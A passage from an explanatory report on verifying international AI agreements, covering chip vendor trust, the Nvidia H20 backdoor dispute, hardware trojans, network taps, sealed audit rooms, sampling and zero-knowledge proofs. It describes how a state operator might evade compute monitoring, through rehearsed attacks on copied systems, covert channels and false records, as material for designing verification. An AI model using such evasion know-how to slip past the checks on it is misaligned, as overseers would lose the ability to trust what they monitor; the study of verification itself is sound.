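Gloria Z suggests using these methods together, because the operator would then have to keep its false accounts consistent across all of them. This is probably the best approach available. A hidden run that used too little power for the meter to detect might still show up in the network traffic or delay the answer to a challenge. But Gloria Z lists the problem among those with no settled design, even for a data centre whose location and equipment are known. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveys 20 mechanisms for governing the use of trained models and rates none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the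 models itself.

The verifier also has to look for chips that the operator never registered, because none of these checks would cover them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests inspecting suspicious sites, examining suppliers' records, and looking for heat and construction work in satellite images. Inspectors could also check declared data centres for hidden rooms. These methods work best for large sites, though inspectors would struggle to find one that was underwater or kept very secret. The 100 GPUs in Gloria Z's example would fit in 13 ordinary eight-GPU servers, which an operator could keep in a single room.

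## Whether rival states can trust the same chip

Every attestation report depends on the chip vendor's word that the signing key belongs to a real chip. A vendor could create a key and certify it as belonging to a processor that does not exist, and a verifier could not tell. Gloria Z considers this reliance on the vendor the biggest open problem.

After the SGAxe attack, verifiers could recover because Intel wanted to help. A dishonest vendor would not revoke its own false keys, and nobody else would know which ones they were. Witnesses who visited every registered processor might notice that one was missing, but they would still need the vendor to tell them which key belonged to each processor.

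A company choosing a cloud provider usually accepts the risk that the chip vendor will certify a false key, because the vendor has thousands of other customers, little to gain from deceiving this one, and a reputation to lose. A state checking a rival's data centres may not accept that risk, because the vendor probably answers to one of the two governments, which could order it to do so and say nothing. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable.

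### What each side suspects

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes a worst case in which the operator is a government allied with all its domestic companies and wants to break the agreement secretly. The verifier is a similar alliance that wants to steal the operator's models, code and training data. Cankaya doubts that either side would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

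The verifier and the operator each fear that the vendor is helping the other. The verifier worries that the vendor could certify false keys, sign firmware that misreports the chip's work, or tell the operator about a flaw it has hidden from everyone else. The operator worries that the chip might contain a back door (a hidden way in) or an off-switch that a rival could use during a crisis.

Which fear applies depends on where the vendor is based. The table takes the United States and China as the two parties.

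| | American operator, Chinese verifier | Chinese operator, American verifier |
|---|---|---|
| American chips | China suspects that the vendor is vouching for false reports | China suspects a back door or off-switch |
| Chinese chips | The United States suspects a back door or off-switch | The United States suspects that the vendor is vouching for false reports |

In every case, the government that distrusts the chip is the one that has no authority over its vendor. Switching to the other country's chips would only give the other government the same reason for distrust.

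### The H20 dispute

China has already publicly raised concerns about backdoors in an American chip, the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on AI chip exports to China. The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On 31 July, about two weeks after the reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks".

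TRT World (2025) quotes the regulator's reasons for summoning Nvidia. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, probably a reference to the Chip Security Act, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. The quoted passage does not name the experts or include any technical findings by the regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

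According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Nvidia spokesperson denied China's accusation, saying the company's chips had no back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. NVIDIA's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It also criticises US policymakers who want hardware controls that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge or consent.

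The regulator may have had commercial motives too. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes a government wary of American control over its supply of advanced GPUs. But the fear of tracking had some basis, since American lawmakers had proposed it. Their proposals made China suspicious of chips that may never have contained a tracking function. Proposals for verifying an AI treaty could have the same effect, particularly if one government made them without consulting the other.

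Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter because it came from the company under suspicion. Nvidia may have added to the suspicion in November 2026, when it announced that some overseas customers would have to run software that checks the location of their GPUs. Customers install this software knowingly, so it is not evidence of a back door in the H20, but a suspicious regulator could still cite it as proof that Nvidia can track chips when it wants to.

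By then, American officials had doubts about Nvidia as well. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026) reports that Huang stepped down during an internal investigation into his relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. He left on 12 November, before the Senate hearing in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Jensen Huang steps down as Nvidia CEO* reports that China's government called the spying allegation "purely unsubstantiated". *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board concluded that nobody had compromised company secrets. A vendor can lose the confidence of both governments at once, whether or not such an allegation is true.

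Nvidia has also stopped supplying the Chinese market, at least officially. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre chips, including the H200, to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports these figures and quotes an analyst who thinks the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for six to twelve more months. He thinks Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon can run many finished models, but says training the next generation on them will be harder.

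If Chinese companies switch to domestic chips, China will have less reason to fear an American off-switch, but an American verifier would then have to decide whether to trust certificates from Huawei.

### Looking for a hidden change in a chip

China has H20s and could take some of them apart. Researchers have studied how much taking a chip apart can reveal, because any buyer of foreign chips has to worry about hardware trojans, which are harmful changes hidden in a chip's circuits during design or manufacture.

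The best-known result concerns dopants, the traces of other elements that a factory adds to silicon to control how each transistor behaves. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) altered a design based on the random number generator in some Intel processors by changing only the dopants in existing transistors. They added no transistors or wires, so the altered circuit had the same visible layout as the original.

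The generator was supposed to produce unpredictable numbers 128 bits long. In the altered version, the attacker could choose how many of the bits were really unpredictable. With 32, for example, the number of possibilities would fall from

*2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 to 2^32 ≈ 4.3 billion*

A computer can easily try 4.3 billion possibilities. Chips use random numbers to make secret keys, so somebody who knew about the change could work out keys that looked secure to everyone else. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and the standard American tests for randomness. Becker and colleagues did not find a trojan in a real Intel processor, and they noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in use.

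They expected the change to escape even an inspector who took the chip apart and photographed its layers with an electron microscope. But Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, made a test chip using the same principle and could distinguish all four possible dopant arrangements with such a microscope. The inspector has to photograph a deeper layer than usual, which takes up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. Cankaya's statement that such trojans are "nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy" is therefore too pessimistic.

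But this examination destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample and have to assume that the rest are the same. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing a random one in every thousand finished devices and photographing at least some of those in detail. A calculation like the one for Shavit's inspections gives inspectors a 63 percent chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, if the tests always recognise a compromised device. The chance falls to about 10 percent for a batch of 100 and 0.1 percent for a single device. Sampling therefore works best against an operator that needs thousands of compromised chips for a secret training run. Aarne and Petrie point out that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, so sampling does little to prevent theft.

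Methods that leave the chip intact are less sensitive. One compares a chip's power use with that of a chip known to be clean. Becker and colleagues say that such comparisons can typically find a trojan only if it is at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the whole design. By that rule, a trojan of several million transistors could go unnoticed in an H100, which has 80 billion. Testers could find smaller trojans in small security chips, but a change to a handful of dopants could go unnoticed there too.

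All these tests also need something to compare the chip with. If the factory secretly alters every chip, inspectors may need to photograph only one to find the change. But if the vendor puts a weakness in the official design, every chip will be unsafe and still match the design.

### What nuclear arms control achieved

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem on a much smaller scale. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead can measure its radiation, but detailed measurements could reveal how the warhead works. An electronic instrument could take the measurements and show the inspector only a yes or a no. But the inspector would worry that the owner had altered the instrument to show a yes for a fake, and the owner would worry that it was secretly recording the design.

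According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust for this work, and have succeeded only with extremely minimal custom chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Cankaya covers this history in only a few sentences, and the paper openly makes bold assertions to invite correction from experts. A specialist might describe the achievements more generously. But the conclusion fits the research on hardware trojans, which also suggests that a suspicious government can thoroughly examine only very simple chips.

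The nuclear research may still be useful for AI verification, because some tasks, such as computing a hash or checking that two results match, need only simple circuits. Repeating part of a training run needs far more powerful chips, and the research offers no precedent for both sides trusting those.

A government can more easily obtain chips that only it has to trust than chips that a rival must trust too. Cankaya mentions that air-defence communications already use programmable chips with specially protected supply chains. But protecting the supply of more complex processors takes years and expensive facilities, even for one country's security agencies, and a rival would have no reason to trust the result.

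### Open designs

OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the security hardware that serves as a chip's root of trust. Gloria Z was pessimistic about open hardware until companies began to support projects like these, and she notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Cryptographic methods and operating systems became public partly because people who distrusted one another all depended on them, and she expects shared security hardware to follow.

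A published design lets each government's engineers look for back doors without relying on the vendor's description. Aarne and Petrie see further advantages over existing commercial designs. Companies usually rush these designs and plan for weaker adversaries. They also often tie the security features so closely to their own secret technology that other manufacturers could not easily copy them.

A published design can still contain a subtle weakness that nobody recognises. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival states could design the security hardware together from the start and justify each choice to one another, so that any choice without a good technical reason would stand out. This would be slow, but it would address the problem more directly than inspecting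 the vendor's finished design.

Engineers can check software more thoroughly than hardware, because they can sometimes prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In *flexHEG*, a talk about Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, Davidad cites HACMS, an American military research project from the 2010s, as evidence that software can be free of exploitable bugs. He is less confident about defences against physical and electromagnetic attacks. Aarne and Petrie also think proofs work better for firmware and the logic of a small processor than for an enclosure. A proof about firmware assumes that the chip carries out its instructions correctly, so it would not expose a trojan in the circuits.

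### Keys that no single party controls

Other proposals would reduce the vendor's power over keys. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a secret from tiny variations that are unique to each chip and that the factory cannot choose. The vendor therefore doesn't have to put a key into the chip or keep a copy of one. Gloria Z sees PUFs as a possible way to avoid trusting the vendor about where a chip's key came from.

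But somebody still has to record that a particular key came from a PUF in a real chip. If only the vendor keeps this record, it can add an entry for a chip that doesn't exist. The vendor could also build a circuit that looked like a PUF but produced a secret the vendor already knew, so inspectors would have to examine the circuit as well.

Gloria Z also suggests spreading trust among several parties by using more keys. For example, a chip's certificate might need signatures from both the vendor and an agency of the rival government, so that neither could certify a false chip alone. The agency's signature would add little unless the agency had seen the chip before signing. Either side could also hold up the other's supply of new chips by refusing to sign. A government might find that hard to accept if its companies were short of computing power.

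Aarne and Petrie apply the idea of shared control to hardware. Two rival groups of countries could each make a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Each group's processor would then block any back door in the other's. The circuit that compares the results still needs an enclosure both groups trust, and Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one group's enclosure inside the other's. They imagine that the extra equipment might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

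### An off-switch the owner knows about

Davidad wants Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees to be trustworthy to the chip's owner as well as to the authority that sets the rules. His requirements answer much of what China said about the H20:

- The hardware must never help anyone to spy on the owner or tamper with the owner's data, even after future firmware updates.
- It must work without sending data out of the building. To check its location, for example, a chip could receive signed satellite broadcasts through a connection that carries data only inwards.
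- It may refuse to run a computation only under a policy that the owner has been able to see, so nobody has a secret means of shutting it down.

These requirements make the off-switch public but do not remove it. Davidad wants the authority to block some computations whatever the owner does, and to update the policies perhaps every ten minutes to respond to emergencies. The owner therefore has to trust whoever can approve an update. Davidad suggests requiring several parties to agree, and allowing updates that permanently rule out certain future restrictions. A state could use such an update to ensure that nobody ever turns off its hospitals' computers, for example.

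This arrangement would suit a government that feared a hidden switch but could accept a shared one, though not a government that refused to let foreigners have any control over its computers. Nvidia, in its blog post, opposes such switches on principle. The requirements describe how the hardware should behave, but an owner would still need evidence that the chip it received behaved that way.

### Watching the factory

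Published designs, mathematical proofs and shared keys all depend on the finished chip matching the design. Evidence that it does has to come largely from the factory, but Gloria Z describes manufacturing and supply chains as still quite opaque.

Aarne and Petrie propose watching production of the guarantee processor from beginning to end:

1. Where possible, the manufacturing machines are locked to the approved design, and an international body has to authorise any change.
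2. Representatives of each major group of countries watch the work in person and through cameras.
3. The chips go to randomly chosen testing centres, which the manufacturer does not run, in packaging that shows signs of tampering.
4. Inspectors test a random sample of finished devices thoroughly and examine some of them under a microscope.
5. Customers receive a random mixture of devices, so nobody can arrange to buy a whole compromised batch.

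Gloria Z objects that giving an auditor access to the factory only moves the need for trust from the vendor to the auditor. The objection is strong against a single auditor but weaker if each government can send its own, because someone who wanted to sabotage the chips would then have to get past several independent checks. The manufacturer would have to let foreign officials watch some of its most valuable processes, and it might well refuse unless its government insisted.

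This much supervision is more realistic for a small guarantee processor than for a whole accelerator. It also does not help with existing chips, which would take years to replace.

Gloria Z and Cankaya draw opposite conclusions from similar difficulties. Gloria Z favours open hardware and expects demand to make each stage of production more transparent. Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to general-purpose processors or accelerators that two rival states could both trust, and to have each side rely on its own devices instead. Gloria Z's hope seems reasonable for small security chips, if governments have years to prepare and can put inspectors in the factory. Cankaya has the better argument about accelerators, especially for an agreement that must start with chips already in data centres.

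## Verification designs that assume an untrusted operator

If rival states cannot share a trusted chip, the operator will have many opportunities to break the rules, because it owns the building and all the hardware in it. Cankaya accepts this and changes the verifier's aim from making every violation impossible to making it likely that a cheating operator is caught.

The new aim also makes a failed attempt riskier for the operator. An openly hostile attacker can keep trying methods until one works, but an operator that wants to stay in a treaty has to escape every check each time it cheats, because a single failure could expose it.

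### The covert adversary

The idea of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) defined the term for settings where parties who distrust each other compute a result from their private data, such as the winner of an auction. Earlier work had mostly assumed either a semi-honest adversary, which follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, or a malicious one, which may do anything. Protocols for semi-honest adversaries gave weak protection, and those for malicious adversaries were rarely efficient enough to use. A covert adversary may also do anything, but it wants to avoid detection. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many companies and governments, for which exposure would be too embarrassing to risk.

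Their definition uses a deterrence factor, *ε*, between 0 and 1. If one party tries to cheat, the others must detect it with a probability of at least *ε*, though the cheating may still succeed. In one of their protocols, a party prepares several encrypted copies of a calculation, and the other party opens all but one to check that they were prepared correctly. With three copies, and a second safeguard set to a matching strength, *ε* is 1/2. With ten copies, it is about 9/10.

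Cankaya turns the idea into a condition for deterring an operator:

*probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating*

Any detection probability above 20 percent would be enough to deter a state that would lose five times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain by cheating, but even certain detection would not deter a state that would lose less than it hoped to gain. Better monitoring can raise only the probability of detection. The loss depends on how the other parties would respond, and a state that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret training run might accept almost any response.

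What a cheater keeps after being caught also matters. In the strictest version of Aumann and Lindell's definition, a cheater who is caught learns nothing. They compare the looser versions to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. An AI treaty would often resemble the looser versions, because an operator caught after a forbidden training run would still have the model. The verifier therefore needs either heavier penalties or checks fast enough to detect the run before it ends.

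Penalties for cheating may depend on convincing other countries that it happened. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) notes that in the original covert model, the honest party cannot prove to others that someone cheated. In 2012 Asharov and Orlandi extended the model so that the honest party could produce evidence that any third party could check. Signed records might provide such evidence under a treaty. But if the verifier built the device that signs them, outsiders would also want evidence that the verifier had not kept a copy of the signing key.

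### Checking a random sample

The verifier can get a high probability of detection without checking everything. Suppose that a share *f* of the operator's records is false and the verifier checks *n* records at random. Then

*chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

If 1 percent of the records are false, a verifier who checks 300 of them has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

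The same calculation also gives an upper limit on the false share when no check fails. A verifier that makes *n* checks and finds nothing wrong can be 95 percent confident that the false share *f* is below roughly 3/*n*, because when *f* is small, (1 − *f*)^*n* is close to *e^(−fn)*, which falls to 5 percent when *fn* is about 3. This table uses Cankaya's figures, slightly rounded.

| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false | False share ruled out with 95% confidence if every check passes |
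|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | Above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | Above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | Above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | Above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Over 99.9% | Above 0.03% |

The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks are about as informative for a billion records as for a million. Shavit's chip inspections rely on similar reasoning, but an inspector has to travel to each chip, whereas a computer can check thousands of records a day.

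The formula holds only if the records are complete, since the verifier cannot sample a job that nobody recorded. The operator must also be unable to choose or predict the samples, or it could ensure that those records were accurate. The verifier should therefore choose the samples only after the operator can no longer change the records.

Random checks are also unlikely to catch a single event. Cankaya gives the example of a group of 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day. With 10,000 random checks a day, the chance of checking any particular request would be about 1 in 1.7 million. Sampling suits rules that an operator would have to break many times, such as a ban on offering a certain model to the public, but it would do little to enforce a ban on one especially dangerous answer.

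### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

Cankaya's working paper, which MIRI published in June 2026, applies these ideas to existing data centres. The system has to be installable within weeks or months. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. These figures are design requirements, not cost estimates.

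The evidence comes from network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges already use them. According to Cankaya, Deutsche Börse had 60 devices in Frankfurt for copying, timestamping and storing its network traffic. The verifier's taps would sit on the cables between a group of AI servers and the rest of the world. Suppose that a user sends a question to a model running on those servers:

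1. The question enters through a tapped cable and the answer leaves the same way, mixed with all the other traffic.
2. The tap divides the traffic into slices and hashes each slice, without interpreting the contents.
3. The hashes, and nothing else, travel to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator an identical copy of this signal.
4. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent no secrets.
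5. The operator stores the traffic and keeps a list, called a manifest, stating which hashes belong to which job.

The verifier cannot read the question or the answer from the hashes, but the operator can no longer alter the data unnoticed. The verifier can later check any slice for as long as the operator has to store the data.

The audits take place in a sealed room inside the data centre, with no connection to the outside except a few controlled optical links. The room has at least three groups of computers, one each for the operator, the verifier and a third party. The groups come from different supply chains and run different software, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Together they might fill only three racks.

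1. The verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into the room through a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the original data, the relevant part of the manifest, and everything else needed to repeat the work, including the model.
3. Each group of computers checks that the data matches the hashes, then runs the computation again.
4. Each group checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
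5. The groups compare their conclusions. If they agree, a short result leaves the room and goes to both parties.

The operator fails outright if it cannot produce data that matches a hash. If the data matches but the computation gives a different answer, the parties have to investigate, because the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. If the groups disagree with each other, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate the disagreement.

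The verifier may not have a fast AI chip that it fully trusts. Cankaya proposes pairing an ordinary accelerator with a much simpler device that the verifier does trust. The simple device gives the accelerator the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, then compares the accelerator's answer with the claimed one. A compromised accelerator would have no access to the claimed answer and so could not copy it, which means it could pass only by doing the calculation correctly.

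Checking a model against an approved list is easy, but judging what people used it for is harder. Cankaya expects AI systems to do much of this judging inside the room. The systems would have to resist text written to mislead them and make few enough errors for both governments to accept the results.

Taps do not record work that stays inside the servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four others, explains that taps at the boundary make it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but do not directly prevent the work. This is a limitation if even a small result would be valuable. Cankaya therefore adds other checks, including a memory challenge that first fills all of a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a few hundred accelerators would take tens of minutes, and filling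 their solid-state drives would take hours.

### Why both sides inspect glass rather than chips

In this design, the two sides never have to trust the same digital device. The verifier builds the taps, and the operator watches everything the taps send. In the sealed room, each side relies on its own computers. The only parts both sides have to trust are the ones that control where information can go, and for these Cankaya chose parts that contain no programmable logic.

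- A splitter divides the light in one optical fibre between two or more fibres, so that both parties receive the same signal. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of the fibres together.
- A one-way link has a laser at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so the receiving end has nothing with which to reply.
- An enclosure around the servers or the audit room stops signals from bypassing the controlled links.

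Inspectors can examine a fused splitter under a microscope and see that it contains only glass, which is much easier than searching a chip for a hardware trojan. They can also replace a splitter and take the original to a laboratory to cut it open.

Optical parts don't remove the problem completely, because a digital device still has to produce the light. The verifier's tap could hide information in the timing or brightness of its signal, so Cankaya would have a device belonging to the operator receive the signal and resend it with fresh light and new timing. Because the operator's device could alter the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's tap for comparison. Each side can detect interference by the other without trusting the other's device.

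Some parts of ordinary network messages must contain unpredictable values, and whoever chooses them could use them to send a hidden message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes that a gateway replace these values with numbers that neither the operator nor the verifier controls. Each side picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

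This approach to mutual distrust is more promising than a jointly designed accelerator, because inspectors need to understand only a few simple objects. Cankaya adds in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that even the taps could be simple enough to inspect physically, since they only collect evidence and other machines do the complicated checks.

### Enclosures, guarded sites and zero-knowledge proofs

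Tamper-evident enclosures, such as the one in FlexHEG, would protect monitoring equipment placed right beside the accelerators. A verifier that could rely on them might need fewer guards. But Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon guarantee an enclosure against a highly capable state whose methods are partly unknown, so he uses seals and similar devices only as an extra layer.

The parties could also guard a whole data centre together. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a scheme with simple monitoring devices in each operator's data centres and a separate "mutually verified data center" that runs confidential checks. It concludes that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will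 be able to spread training across many small data centres, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work.

Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring a site's exits. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a simplified account of Cankaya's design, describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Like the taps, this arrangement checked what left the site without requiring full access to the work inside, although a missile is much easier to recognise than a forbidden computation.

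A shared site needs fewer rooms and guards than an audit room in every data centre, but operators would have to send their models and users' data there. Cankaya prefers a design in which the models and data never leave the operator's building, even in encrypted form. The choice depends on whether the operator worries more about sending them off-site or about hosting the verifier's computers.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* gives the parties more choice about who repeats the work. The operator could do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could do it inside one that the operator controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove the result of a computation without revealing the private data behind it.

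With such a proof, an operator could show that an approved model had produced a particular answer without giving the model to anyone. The verifier would check the proof mathematically, so it would need no computers in a sealed room. The verifier would still need the taps, because each proof covers only the job it describes.

The main drawback has been the cost of producing the proofs. Cankaya uses figures from zkLLM, a system from 2024, which took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a text of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). At that speed,

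*86,400 seconds in a day / 803 ≈ 108 proofs per GPU per day*

One hundred GPUs, or 0.05 percent of the group of 200,000, could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. By the 3/*n* rule, a day without a failure would rule out a false share above about 0.028 percent. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as much computing per proof, which would raise the share of GPUs needed to 0.5 percent. That estimate extends a trend far beyond the models in the original tests, though newer systems may be faster.

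Sampling therefore makes the amount of computation look manageable, but two technical problems remain. These proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, and nobody has yet reproduced that rounding exactly in a proof for a large language model. Standard proof systems also hide a model's weights but not its architecture, which many companies would be almost as reluctant to reveal. Researchers have hidden the architecture too, but only for an older kind of network used mainly for images.

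| Design | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps and repeated work | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware | Many parts exist, but no complete system | Their own computers, the shared optical parts, and the guards |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | Aarne and Petrie imagine 5% to 10% of the chip's cost | Partial prototypes | The enclosure and the security chips inside it |
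| Mutually guarded data centre | A dedicated site and permanent inspectors | Harack and colleagues expect it to take a few years of serious effort | The guards, the building, and the equipment inside |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 803 GPU-seconds per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model | Works in research tests, without exact rounding | The mathematics, and the taps that record the work |

Cankaya treats the sealed room as the first plan and zero-knowledge proofs as a replacement if they improve enough. That order seems right for an agreement that has to start soon. If the agreement could wait several years, proofs would be more attractive because they would remove the sealed room, which worries the operator most.

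### Can anyone repeat an AI computation exactly?

Repeating the work is a clear test only if honest work produces the same result each time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a verifier may struggle to replicate even an honest operator's program, because the results can depend on the type of chip and on random behaviour in the hardware.

Most of the differences come from rounding. Suppose a calculator keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101. An AI chip adds huge quantities of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change with the software or with how many requests the chip is handling at once.

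A verifier could accept answers that nearly match, but it could not explain the remaining differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* finds that such unexplained variation in model outputs could hide far more information than any other channel through its gateway.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that for inference most of this variation is predictable. Tests on several Nvidia GPUs, using ordinary software, gave identical results down to the last bit when certain conditions stayed the same. The operator would have to record five things:

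- the type of GPU;
- the exact model weights;
- how it divided the work among the GPUs;
- the software versions;
- the number of requests in each batch.

Only the last of these changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one number per step. Results were the same across GPUs of the same type and did not depend on the contents of the other requests in a batch.

The exceptions were some models that store their weights as compressed integers. One piece of software for these models added numbers in whatever order they arrived, so even identical runs gave different results. Another piece of software for the same model avoided the problem. An agreement could therefore require operators to avoid software that adds numbers in a varying order, apparently with little disadvantage.

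Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests, it correctly predicted every bit of the results from four types of Nvidia GPU. Most of the tests covered separate parts of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, but one covered a pass through all its layers. A verifier might thus use processors from its own country to check an operator's work, without buying the operator's brand of chip. The program is a proof of concept that Cankaya has not optimised for speed, so it may be too slow for large models.

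These results make exact repetition a much smaller obstacle for inference than earlier papers suggested, but it is still a problem for training. *If you can't trust, then verify* points out that repeating part of a large training run could require the whole data centre, because all its machines exchange results after every step. The taps would also have to handle far more traffic or surround the entire training cluster.

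Newer training methods let separate groups of machines work for longer between exchanges of results. The same article speculates that a verifier could then repeat one group's share of the training, if training can be made exactly repeatable. Nobody has shown that this works on a frontier model. For now, the design is better for showing that a data centre declared for inference is doing what its operator claims than for checking the details of a declared training run.

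### Rehearsed attacks and innocent faults

A covert adversary is easier to deter if it cannot be sure that an attack will work. But Cankaya acknowledges that an operator could build a copy of the verification system, test attacks on it in secret, and then use only those that worked reliably.

Cankaya replies that the operator would have to defeat all the layers at once, on every attempt. The operator would have to make the verifier's equipment produce convincing false evidence, because if it only shut the equipment down, the verifier would notice that the hashes or audit results had stopped. The verifier can also examine old records with newer software that the operator's copy could not have included.

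These are good reasons to think cheating would be difficult, but they don't supply a probability. The sampling formula gives the chance of selecting a false record, not the chance that the whole system has a flaw known only to the operator. A government should therefore be wary of treating a 95 percent result from the formula as a 95 percent chance of catching a capable state.

Innocent faults can look like cheating. If repeating a computation gives a different answer, the cause could be cheating, a software bug, or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. The system will not deter operators who can blame every mismatch on a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

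Faults also make sampling less precise. Suppose ordinary faults spoil one record in a thousand. A verifier making 10,000 checks a day would then typically find about ten mismatches, and eleven would not look suspicious. The 0.03 percent in the table assumes every check passes, so this verifier could not claim that level of confidence.

Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn how often it fails and why. The parties would also need to agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches, with each stage revealing more information until they can identify the cause. *If you can't trust, then verify* suggests that a team of people or a neutral third party's computer could examine the data inside the sealed room. The working paper leaves the details to negotiators. This is a serious gap because the deterrence condition depends on a penalty that will actually follow.

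### The guards

The design relies on people and physical security instead of trusted chips. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves the data centre and of the equipment they touch. Cameras or guards would also watch the perimeter and the cables to the taps. The verifier's sensors would monitor for unexpected radio or sound signals and send out only an alarm. Inspectors would occasionally examine the optical parts, the seals and the sensors.

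The operator could bypass the taps if it had another way to communicate with its servers. Cankaya thinks defenders can reduce such leaks to a very low rate with shielding, filters and deliberate noise, but does not expect them to eliminate the leaks entirely. Most existing shielding for secret government rooms is unsuitable for mass production. Some power-line filters, for example, are made in small numbers and assembled largely by hand.

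The audit room needs stricter protection because it holds both the operator's secrets and the verifier's computers, so even a tiny leak could matter. But three racks are much easier to guard closely than a whole data centre.

Guards can be bribed or coerced, and the operator's government controls the roads and police around the site. To protect the operator, Cankaya suggests teams of inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another. Such teams would also help the verifier. They have an advantage over a vendor's certificate because each government can choose and question its own people but cannot question a foreign chip designer.

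*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres. A government could refuse access or expel the inspectors, but either would be an open breach, which a covert adversary has reason to avoid. Inspections cannot cover a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

### What engineers have built so far

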